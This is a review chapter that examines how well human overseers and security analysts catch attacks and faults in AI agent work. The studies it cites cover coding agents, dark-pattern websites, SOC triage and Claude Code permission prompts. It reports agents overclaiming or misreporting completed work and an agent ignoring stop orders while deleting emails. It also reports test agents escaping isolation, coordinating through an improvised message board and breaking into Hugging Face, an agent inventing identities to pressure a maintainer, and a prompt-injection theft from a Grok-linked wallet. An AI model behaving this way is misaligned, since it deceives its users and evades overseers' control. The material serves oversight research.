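People may miss an attack because they do not check the agent's work, or because they check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded people's behaviour in enough detail to tell these two causes apart. The researchers planted ordinary-looking programming errors in an AI agent's code and used no attackers, so the results cannot show how often people catch deliberate sabotage. They do show whether people become suspicious of work that looks normal, as overseers must to catch either attacks or faults.

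Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent flaw, which broke a written requirement but still passed the check. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work.

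They readily identified the visible failures, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent flaws that had a usable result (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different choice of flaws could have changed the average substantially.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so they rarely failed because they did nothing. In 23 cases the checks were only general, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases participants examined a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the flaw. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the flaw in 26. Two other repairs succeeded in different ways.

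In one task, a reasonable check could miss the agent's error. The agent had to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds. A participant who tested a cancelled charge would have found nothing wrong. To find the error, she had to enter a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a flaw (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking overseers how confident they are would therefore reveal little about whether they have missed something. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful when compared between tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent flaw and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves more thorough on the task where they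 fixed the flaw.

The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and logged their typing and cursor movements. Across the whole group, people moved their eyes less when they fixed a flaw than when they missed one. This pattern did not hold among the 16 participants who did both, so it may have reflected differences between people more than differences in attention. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish success from failure either.

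Time was a better sign of whether participants would catch the flaw. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the flaw, so the figures do not prove that slower work leads to better detection. The amount of typing and cursor movement, adjusted for the length of the task, did not distinguish the two groups, so an employer who judged overseers by their activity could easily misjudge how effective they were.

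Programming experience seemed to help, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The apparent benefit of programming experience does not necessarily conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, because the skill needed to judge whether code handles refunds correctly may not help a programmer recognise that somebody has tampered with the agent.

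Detection also improved from 27.8% in the first three tasks to 51.4% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first solutions had performed. They did not check more often afterwards, but more of them recognised the flaw. The improvement may be due to feedback, practice or the suspicion that the tasks contained traps.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If the difference is real, one correct result after a visible failure may be enough to make an overseer less careful again.

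Real attacks could be harder to find than these flaws. Every participant had a list of requirements, and each silent flaw broke one of them. An attacker might leave all the requested functionality intact and add something unwanted that no requirement mentions. Participants also judged only one short function at a time.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An overseer who watches an agent work might intervene before any harm occurs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* using dark patterns, which are website designs that steer visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. For instance, a shop might pre-tick a box that permits data sharing or add an unrequested item to the basket. Because the website's own design manipulates the visitor, no outsider has to break in.

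Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI. Each task used a different type of dark pattern, and the researchers did not tell them what the study was about. In the overseeing tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator working, with its written plan beside the web page. They could pause the recording, let it continue as a sign of approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed.

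Overseers avoided the manipulation 85% of the time on average across the 16 tasks, compared with 72% for people working alone. Tang and colleagues write that people did better with the agent in 14 tasks, but their figures show improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so one person's decision could move a task's result by nine percentage points.

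However, the comparison is with people working alone, not with the agent working alone. In earlier tests, Operator never fell for the manipulation on its own, avoiding it in 11 of the 16 tasks and asking for confirmation in the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, much of the improvement may have come from the agent.

The results for the two groups of tasks support this suspicion. In tasks where Operator could avoid the manipulation without help, overseers avoided it 98% of the time, compared with 90% for people working alone. In tasks where Operator stopped to ask the overseer to decide, overseers avoided it only 54% of the time. People working alone avoided it 33% of the time in those tasks, so supervision still helped.

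The overseers would have had more to correct with a weaker agent. DeepSeek V3, another model in the earlier tests, fell for six of the 16 dark patterns. The researchers chose the best agent because they wanted to study supervision rather than the correction of obvious mistakes. Their experiment therefore does not show how much overseers would contribute when an agent needs them.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the plan and the web page, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

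Avoidance could rise while awareness fell because overseers often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from manipulation they had not recognised. The same habit could protect against unfamiliar attacks, since a person can stop an agent without knowing what is wrong with it. It would also stop a lot of legitimate work if harmless agents often behaved unexpectedly, but the experiment could not measure this because it included no honest websites.

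### Why an agent's final report is weak evidence

Many users give an agent a task, do something else while it works, and read its report at the end. That report may look harmless, as the email assistant's did after it had forwarded the private file.

In the public prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attackers deliberately tried to elicit such replies, and about 3% of some 272,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate was 4.8% for agents using tools such as shopping or health services, 3.1% for agents operating a computer through its screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

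When an attack produced the harmful action, the model's reply gave no sign of the attack in roughly half of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. Participants were trying to get such replies, so the proportions may be lower when attackers do not care about being discovered. Still, a model that rarely obeys planted instructions may not reveal the attack when it does obey them.

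Agents' reports are also unreliable when no attacker is involved. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files and report how they had done so. They compared the reports with records of what the agents had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line of a file counted as reading it. In 52.8% of the reports on these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files.

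The files contained planted errors, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Both groups claimed a complete review, so a user could not have told them apart by that claim.

Ordinary work produces similar problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate collection of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, most had overstated the success of the work. One agent, for example, reported that it had repaired a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Dealing with such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.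 *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also counts 679 user complaints (10.3% of its collection) about agents that misdescribed what they had done.

A false report is therefore poor evidence of an attack. Suppose one task in 1,000 is under attack and every attack leads to a false claim in the report. If 37% of the other reports also contain a false claim, only about one false report in 370 comes from an attacked agent. An overseer who has seen many exaggerated reports has good reason to assume the next one is another exaggeration.

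Comparing reports with the agent's records would catch many false claims, and software can do much of this. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the record of the work. It scored 93% (the average of its F1 scores for accurate and inaccurate reports), about 13 percentage points higher than the same AI model scored when simply asked to find false claims. But a detector that only checks claims cannot find an action that the report leaves out. To discover the forwarded file, someone would have to go through the recorded actions and ask whether the user had wanted each one.

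### What the experiments leave untested

The three experiments with human overseers differ in what people could see and in what the researchers counted as success:

| Study | Participants | Task | What the overseer could see | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 people recruited online | Office and everyday tasks with compromised agents | The agent's replies and material such as CVs or an inbox | Passive notice, persistent reminder or interrupting alert | 8.6%, 20.0% and 25.0% of attacks noticed |
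| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Programming with an agent that sometimes made errors | Requirements, code, test results and the agent's answers | None for silent flaws | 39% of silent flaws fixed |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 adults | Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites | A recording of the agent's screen and its written plan | None, though the agent sometimes asked for confirmation | Manipulation avoided in 85% of cases, often without recognition |

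The percentages cannot be used to rank the forms of supervision, because success meant something different in each experiment. People supervising the compromised agents succeeded if they had even a vague suspicion, whereas the programmers had to repair the code. On the manipulative websites, an overseer could succeed by stopping the agent for an unrelated reason.

The experimental sessions with compromised agents lasted about 40 minutes and those on manipulative websites about an hour, so they could not measure how attention declines over a full day or over months of uneventful use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, frequent and uninformative approval prompts lead users to allow everything.

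Problems were also far more common in these experiments than attacks would be in ordinary work. Every agent was compromised in one experiment, every website was manipulative in another, and two-thirds of the programming tasks contained an error. People tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, so these results probably overstate how often participants would catch an occasional attack.

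None of the experiments used staff whose job was to oversee AI agents. Li's participants included IT professionals, but no analysts trained to investigate compromised agents and authorised to suspend them. More than 90% of participants who noticed an attack after a reminder or an alert said they would be more cautious in future, but nobody tested whether they were. The programmers' improvement after feedback is more encouraging, although it was measured over only three further tasks in the same session.

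Real attackers might also be more capable than those in the experiments. Li and colleagues prepared their attacks in advance and did not adapt them to what a participant trusted or checked. None of the experiments compared overseers who had an independent record, such as a mail server's list of outgoing messages, with overseers who had to rely on what the agent showed them.

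## Studies of monitoring in working organisations

Participants in the agent experiments knew they were being studied and finished in a single session. Security analysts look for attacks week after week as their job, and some now use language models to do it. Many programmers have also become part-time overseers, because their coding agents prompt them to approve actions. Records of this everyday work show how much people have to check and what habits they form, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed.

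### From alert to decision

Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors their computers and networks for signs of attack. Some employ their own analysts and others pay an outside company. Automated detectors send alerts to a central system, which combines them with logs and other records using rules that analysts write. When a rule matches, the system raises an alarm, and an analyst decides whether the activity is harmless or needs further investigation.

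Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied monitoring for 14 months at the security operations centre (SOC) of a large university. One recurring alert was for a campus computer contacting a tunnel service, which lets people on the internet reach a program on a private machine. A student might set up a tunnel for a project, but an intruder could use one to control a computer they had broken into.

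To find out which it is, an analyst first checks databases of malicious addresses for the outside address. She searches the central logs for the computer that contacted it, uses another tool to match that computer's temporary network address to a device, and looks up the device's owner in a fourth system. She spends most of her time copying results from one system to the next. Deciding takes far less time, and requires knowing that tunnels are common among students who run their own devices, a fact that none of the tools record. If nothing else looks wrong, she closes the ticket as harmless and attaches a report with screenshots of what she found.

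### What analysts mean by a false alarm

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 SOC practitioners and interviews with 21. The interviewees worked in seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. The researchers reached them through senior managers, so the sample was not random. The study predates the widespread use of language models, and only two of the 20 survey participants used any security tool based on machine learning.

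The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's impression, not a measurement. He said that 99% of his team's alarms were false but that the team still had to look at them. Other figures varied widely. One survey participant found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. Fourteen of the 20 survey participants agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

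In the interviews, analysts distinguished a tool's mistakes from what one of them called "benign triggers", where the rule works as intended but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the behaviour. For example, a rule that reports outdated versions of the Java software platform will keep firing at a company that deliberately keeps them for its old systems. Another SOC had a customer who sold a kind of folding table called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, and attackers try to slip such commands into websites. The analysts could not switch the rule off, even though they thought it was a poor one.

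Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the alarms analysts called false were benign triggers, meaning the tool had correctly detected activity that was harmless in that organisation. Benign triggers and the tool's mistakes both take up an analyst's time, but better detection software can reduce only the mistakes. A benign trigger will recur until someone configures the software to recognise what is normal for that organisation.

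Analysts judged many alarms by what they knew of the organisation. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company until it learned that the customer had just bought that company. Another team was puzzled when a customer's network fell silent on a Friday, until it realised that the customer kept different working hours. A third spent a lot of effort on a flood of network test messages that came from a new security tool nobody had told it about.

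These cases also show how easily an analyst can lack such knowledge. Analysts at outside companies often knew even less. One said that some customers' network diagrams were classified, so an analyst might never see them. These companies also felt pressure to report anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent. The customer then has to judge the alarm, and may know the context but has less training in recognising attacks.

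Fourteen of the 20 survey participants also agreed that human analysts can detect anomalies that automated systems miss, but the survey did not test this claim.

In a smaller study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested analysts' judgement by showing 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) actual alarms from their own workplace and asking whether each one pointed to a true security problem. They were right in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their answers correctly. The 83% covers true and false alarms together, so it does not show what share of the true problems they recognised. If most of the alarms were false, someone who dismissed every alarm would also score well.

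The poor justifications could mean that the analysts relied on experience they found hard to put into words, or that some of their correct answers were lucky. In both cases, a colleague who later reviews the decision has little information to judge it by. This makes it harder for organisations to have a second person check an overseer's reasons, as Laux proposes.

### Analysts who work with language models

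Banstola and colleagues summarise a study by Singh and others of 3,090 queries that 45 security operations centre (SOC) analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly wanted help interpreting technical records and wording their reports, and made the decisions themselves.

At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues built an AI agent called the Companion. Two of the researchers had worked there as analysts and designed it around the lookups they did every day. The Companion reads a ticket, queries the systems an analyst would, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can only read data, so a mistaken investigation wastes time but changes nothing on the network. Experienced analysts could choose whether to use it, and six of them ran 108 tickets through it between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the six accounted for 100 of those tickets.

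The analysts reused all or part of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 final reports (91%). They accepted its verdict less often, in 72 cases (67%). The published counts show in which direction they changed it:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst's verdict was less serious | Analyst's verdict was more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | not possible | 0 |
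| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | not possible |

Analysts lowered the Companion's verdict 34 times and raised it twice. They often had good reason. Fifteen of the uncertain tickets that they closed as harmless were tunnel alerts, which they judged using knowledge of student behaviour that the Companion lacked. In another case, the Companion treated malware that the alert mentioned only as an example as if it were present on the computer. But several disagreements were matters of judgement. In four cases, the firewall had already blocked traffic that matched a known attack, and the analyst and the Companion rated the same evidence differently.

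The Companion called 38 tickets harmless, and the analysts agreed every time. These tickets matter most for catching attacks, because if the Companion overlooked an attack in one of them, the analyst did too, and the ticket would look like any other closed case. The analysts may have been right about all 38, but Banstola and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets. Without such a check, agreement between an analyst and an AI assistant cannot be counted as evidence that both are correct, especially since the analysts read the assistant's verdict before writing their own.

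The effect on workload is also uncertain. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of the time per ticket. They measured how long tickets took with the Companion but had only the analysts' estimates of how long they took without it. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and thought a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand. Another had a median of 20.6 minutes, although she had estimated 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, so the savings might not extend to the rest of the queue.

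Trust depended heavily on whether the analysts could check the evidence. At first the Companion reported its findings as text, and the analysts used it for only three tickets in four weeks. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. The language model could not produce images, so the screenshots gave analysts a record of the source that the model had not generated. Over the last four weeks of measurement, the analysts used the Companion for almost half of the SOC's tickets. Other changes and growing familiarity may also have contributed, and three early tickets are too few for a proper comparison.

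The analysts copied at least some of the screenshots into 95 of the 105 later reports, but screenshots help only if someone looks at them, and the records do not show how closely the analysts did. The analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. In one of these messages, an analyst asked about the source of a web address that the Companion had listed as suspicious, which revealed that the Companion had invented the address. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is a single case, and it depended on a follow-up question, which the analysts rarely asked.

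In 26 cases, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty. If the analyst had resolved the doubt, this made the report more accurate, but later readers would not know the doubt had existed. By the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This reliance is convenient while the Companion works, but it means analysts less often form a view before seeing the Companion's output.

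*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 security operations centre (SOC) practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models and valued them for summaries and reports, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks, partly because the models lacked information about the organisation. For example, one manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft.

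The participants rated over-reliance highest of the five risks that the interviewers described. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. The reasons participants gave for over-reliance included time pressure, fatigue and growing familiarity. One manager expected staff to skip a review because the tool had worked well so far, then skip it "again and again", until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. Another manager described the change as going from "chasing ghosts" to "missed attacks".

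That remark expresses a fear, because the interviews provide no count of missed attacks before or after. The researchers had also defined over-reliance to participants as something that may reduce necessary oversight, which could have influenced the ratings. However, participants raised prompt injection and poisoned data without being asked. One had found that a misconfigured AI assistant gave access to all employees' salaries, and another wanted SOCs to write procedures for attacks on language models.

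Most participants wanted people to verify a model's output, and a majority thought models should err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a human. Over a day of events, this would give analysts even more harmless alerts to review.

Participants recommended more safeguards than they reported using. Almost all mentioned giving models access to the organisation's own documents to make answers more reliable, but only one had done so. Many felt that competition forced them to adopt the models anyway. Managers also had trouble seeing how their staff used AI. One said that employees forwarded company data to private email accounts so they could enter it into ChatGPT.

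### How programmers supervise coding agents

The largest body of data on people who supervise AI agents at work comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command. Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so these requests quickly become numerous.

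Users can also let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes with experience, using a privacy-protecting tool to analyse millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through other companies' software. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, as Resilient Cyber's commentary *The Human in the Loop Illusion* points out.

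Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (rounds of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. The two trends are consistent if experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. New users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action when the prompt appears. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the increase in interruptions as small compared with the freedom users had granted.

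Neither figure measures how well people supervise. A programmer may interrupt for reasons that have little to do with security, such as when the agent has misunderstood the task, is taking too long or has given her a better idea. Users with 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who distrust agents may give up after a few. Anthropic notes that some of the increase in automatic approval may reflect users changing a cautious default setting to suit their preferences.

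*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%, which Resilient Cyber also discusses. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. The rule covered all commands for 5%, and another 43% had exempted programming tools such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

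Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. It therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. It also has data that no outside researcher could collect.

### Why users approve almost everything

Users might approve 97% of requests because they have stopped paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", or because they are paying attention and the agent almost always asks to do something harmless, such as running a test.

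The approval rate does not show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user rejects all ten, along with 290 harmless ones because she wants the work done differently, so her approval rate is 97%. A careless user rejects the same 290 harmless prompts but only one of the dangerous ones. He approves nine dangerous actions, yet his approval rate is 97.1%, almost the same as hers.

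The figure also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. If the most trusting users see few prompts, those who still answer them may be more cautious than average. If people exempt mainly routine commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts should involve risky ones. In either case, a 97% approval rate would be more worrying than it first appears.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything they see. But a plan invites disagreement about what to build, while a permission prompt usually concerns a small step towards something the user has already requested. The difference in behaviour could mean that users read plans more carefully, or just that they find more in them to dislike.

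To tell whether users approve prompts carelessly or because the prompts are harmless, researchers would need to know which prompts were dangerous. They could have independent experts grade a random sample of real prompts without seeing the users' answers, then compare how often users rejected the dangerous and the harmless ones. Inattentive users would reject both at similar rates. Response times would help less, because a programmer who is paying attention can recognise a familiar command in a second.

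In a controlled study, Anthropic tested whether people would reject dangerous permission prompts from an AI agent. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

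This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous actions without noticing or caring, and the approvals can't be explained by the requests being harmless. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of this, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have felt that nothing was at stake because neither the code nor the computer was theirs. Testers who clicked through quickly would also have reached 50 prompts sooner, so the later group may have contained more careless people.

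Programmers working on their own projects might therefore do better than 13.6%. But they would encounter dangerous commands far less often than once per session, which could make them do worse. Anthropic could narrow this down by reporting how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. If they rejected 3% of those, as ordinary users do, they were at least somewhat more suspicious of the dangerous ones.

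The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed (about 5%) and 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that were hard for the software seem to have been somewhat harder for people too. The correlation was weak, about 0.09. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been unrelated. The testers added little because they caught few commands of any kind. A fair comparison would also require the number of harmless commands that the software blocked, which Anthropic does not give for this study.

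Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety systems did not flag, which would include any attack that both the user and the software had missed.

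## Incident reports on who noticed the problem and how late

An attack that both the user and the software missed can still be discovered later, when a victim complains, the damage becomes obvious or an investigator reviews the logs. Reports of such incidents have an advantage over experiments because the people involved had no reason to expect trouble. The questions for each incident are what the first sign was, whether a person or a detector noticed it, how long that took and whether anyone could stop what was happening. Most of the answers come from the organisations involved, whose accounts may be biased by a desire to protect their reputations.

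### Two older cases from industrial plants

Neither Stuxnet nor the Oldsmar water plant incident involved AI, but people still cite both in arguments about whether operators notice attacks.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by interfering with their controllers. Ralph Langner, a German security consultant who analysed the code, described in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) what the operators would have seen. One version of the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. A later version, which changed the centrifuges' speed, left the old speeds on the screens. The operators were therefore like an overseer whose display uses the water tank's falsified gauge.

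Sound gave the staff an independent channel. Langner thought that experienced staff could have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall. Instead, VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm in June 2010 while examining a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. The version that changed the speeds was about a year old by then.

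The county sheriff said that an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, caught an attack as it happened. By the sheriff's account, the operator saw someone connect to his computer remotely on the morning of 5 February 2021 and thought little of it, because his supervisor often did so. Early that afternoon he saw the cursor move across the screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He set it back at once. The sheriff added that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would probably have caught the change.

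On this account, the same operator dismissed one remote session and stopped another a few hours later. Remote access was ordinary at the plant, but he knew nobody would want that much sodium hydroxide in the water.

In 2023, however, Oldsmar's former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called the episode a "non-event" and said the operator had probably changed the setting himself by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted outside intrusion had caused it. The most famous example of an operator catching a cyberattack may therefore be an operator correcting his own mistake. That would still support having someone watch for dangerous settings, but it would not show how well people recognise attackers.

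### A theft through an AI wallet assistant

Bankr is an AI assistant that makes cryptocurrency transactions on command. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026, an attacker used a prompt injection to make Grok issue a transfer instruction, which Bankr carried out. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the value of the stolen tokens at about $174,000, within the $150,000 to $200,000 range given in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a public incident database.

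Bankr treated this as a valid order from the account that controlled the wallet. An overseer who read only Bankr's log would have had the same difficulty as the email assistant's administrator. The size of the transfer might have made the overseer suspicious, but stopping it would have required seeing it before Bankr sent the money.

The blockchain publicly recorded the transfer and the recipient's address, so the theft was easy to reconstruct, but the attacker still moved the money on quickly. According to ThreatCluster's security news digest *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, the attacker returned 80% of it after being identified and contacted. Bankr's public explanation covered how Grok came to give the order, so it is not evidence that an overseer or a detector noticed the theft in progress.

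Bankr had another incident on 19 May. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* quotes the company's announcement that it had identified an attacker with access to 14 wallets, had temporarily locked the system and would reimburse all losses. This time the company evidently could stop its assistant, though only after the attacker had gained access. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr. If he was right, that kind of attack was still possible after two weeks of publicity about the earlier theft.

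### An inbox and an open-source project

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. According to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), the agent instead began deleting messages and ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone. She had to hurry to her computer to shut it down, and by then it had deleted hundreds of messages.

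No attacker was involved, and Yue noticed the problem easily because she was watching, knew what she had asked for and saw the messages disappear. She lacked causal power, one of the four conditions that Sterz, Baum and colleagues set for effective oversight. Her stop orders were just more messages to the agent, so they could work only if it obeyed them. Ending the program at the computer did not require the agent's cooperation. She may not be unusual, since 60% of organisations don't know how to stop an erring agent quickly, according to a report by the company Kiteworks cited in Il Foglio.

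Maintainers of open-source projects have a more reliable way to stop unwanted changes, because outsiders' code enters a project only if a maintainer accepts it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber evaluation more than 100 times, and in 10 of the runs the agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In one, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who spotted the problem and refused the code. This account comes from a press release on ITWeb by Arctic Wolf, which sells security monitoring by AI agents and human analysts.

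The maintainer caught the problem before any harm occurred, which is rare among these cases. However, the maintainer's job was to judge code, whoever had written it, not to oversee the agent in the strict sense. A malicious contribution from a human stranger would have looked much the same. The case is good evidence for reviewing changes before accepting them, but the maintainer could not have helped with the other nine runs, in which the agent did something else.

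### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using the agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The incident was therefore anomalous behaviour for OpenAI and an outside attack for Hugging Face, and each company had its own chances to notice it.

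OpenAI's staff saw the first signs more than six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, where agents left notes for one another, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and found that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

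On 4 July the agents used the software store so heavily that it became unavailable, and another alert followed the next day. Responders then found an unauthorised user and other changes that required administrator rights. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and four days later agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

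At OpenAI, detection worked several times before the break-in, and people investigated the findings but misinterpreted them. A hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, so the on-call staff may have assumed that harmless test activity had triggered the June alert. They knew enough to recognise what the agents were doing and apparently had the authority to stop it, but did not judge it dangerous enough to do so.

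Software detected the intrusion at Hugging Face before any person did. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system in which a language model sorts signals from various security tools, and says the connection between those signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's later and less favourable technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), says the software had assembled "a coherent attack signal", as quoted in *The agent was cheating on a test*, an article by the security vendor Anzenna. But the software then failed to raise the alert's priority, and nobody called the person on duty.

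noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the same document differently and says that the software never connected the signals. That contradicts Hugging Face's own disclosure, but both summaries agree that the alert did not get the priority it needed. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the company's defences had blocked many attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Security software often records a blocked attempt as mere information, which makes sense for one attempt but not for a persistent series.

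The delay mattered because the agents worked fast. They first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on Saturday 11 July, and by OpenAI's account they needed less than 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. By the time Hugging Face's security team cut off their network access on Monday 13 July, the agents had taken credentials, internal data and private code. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

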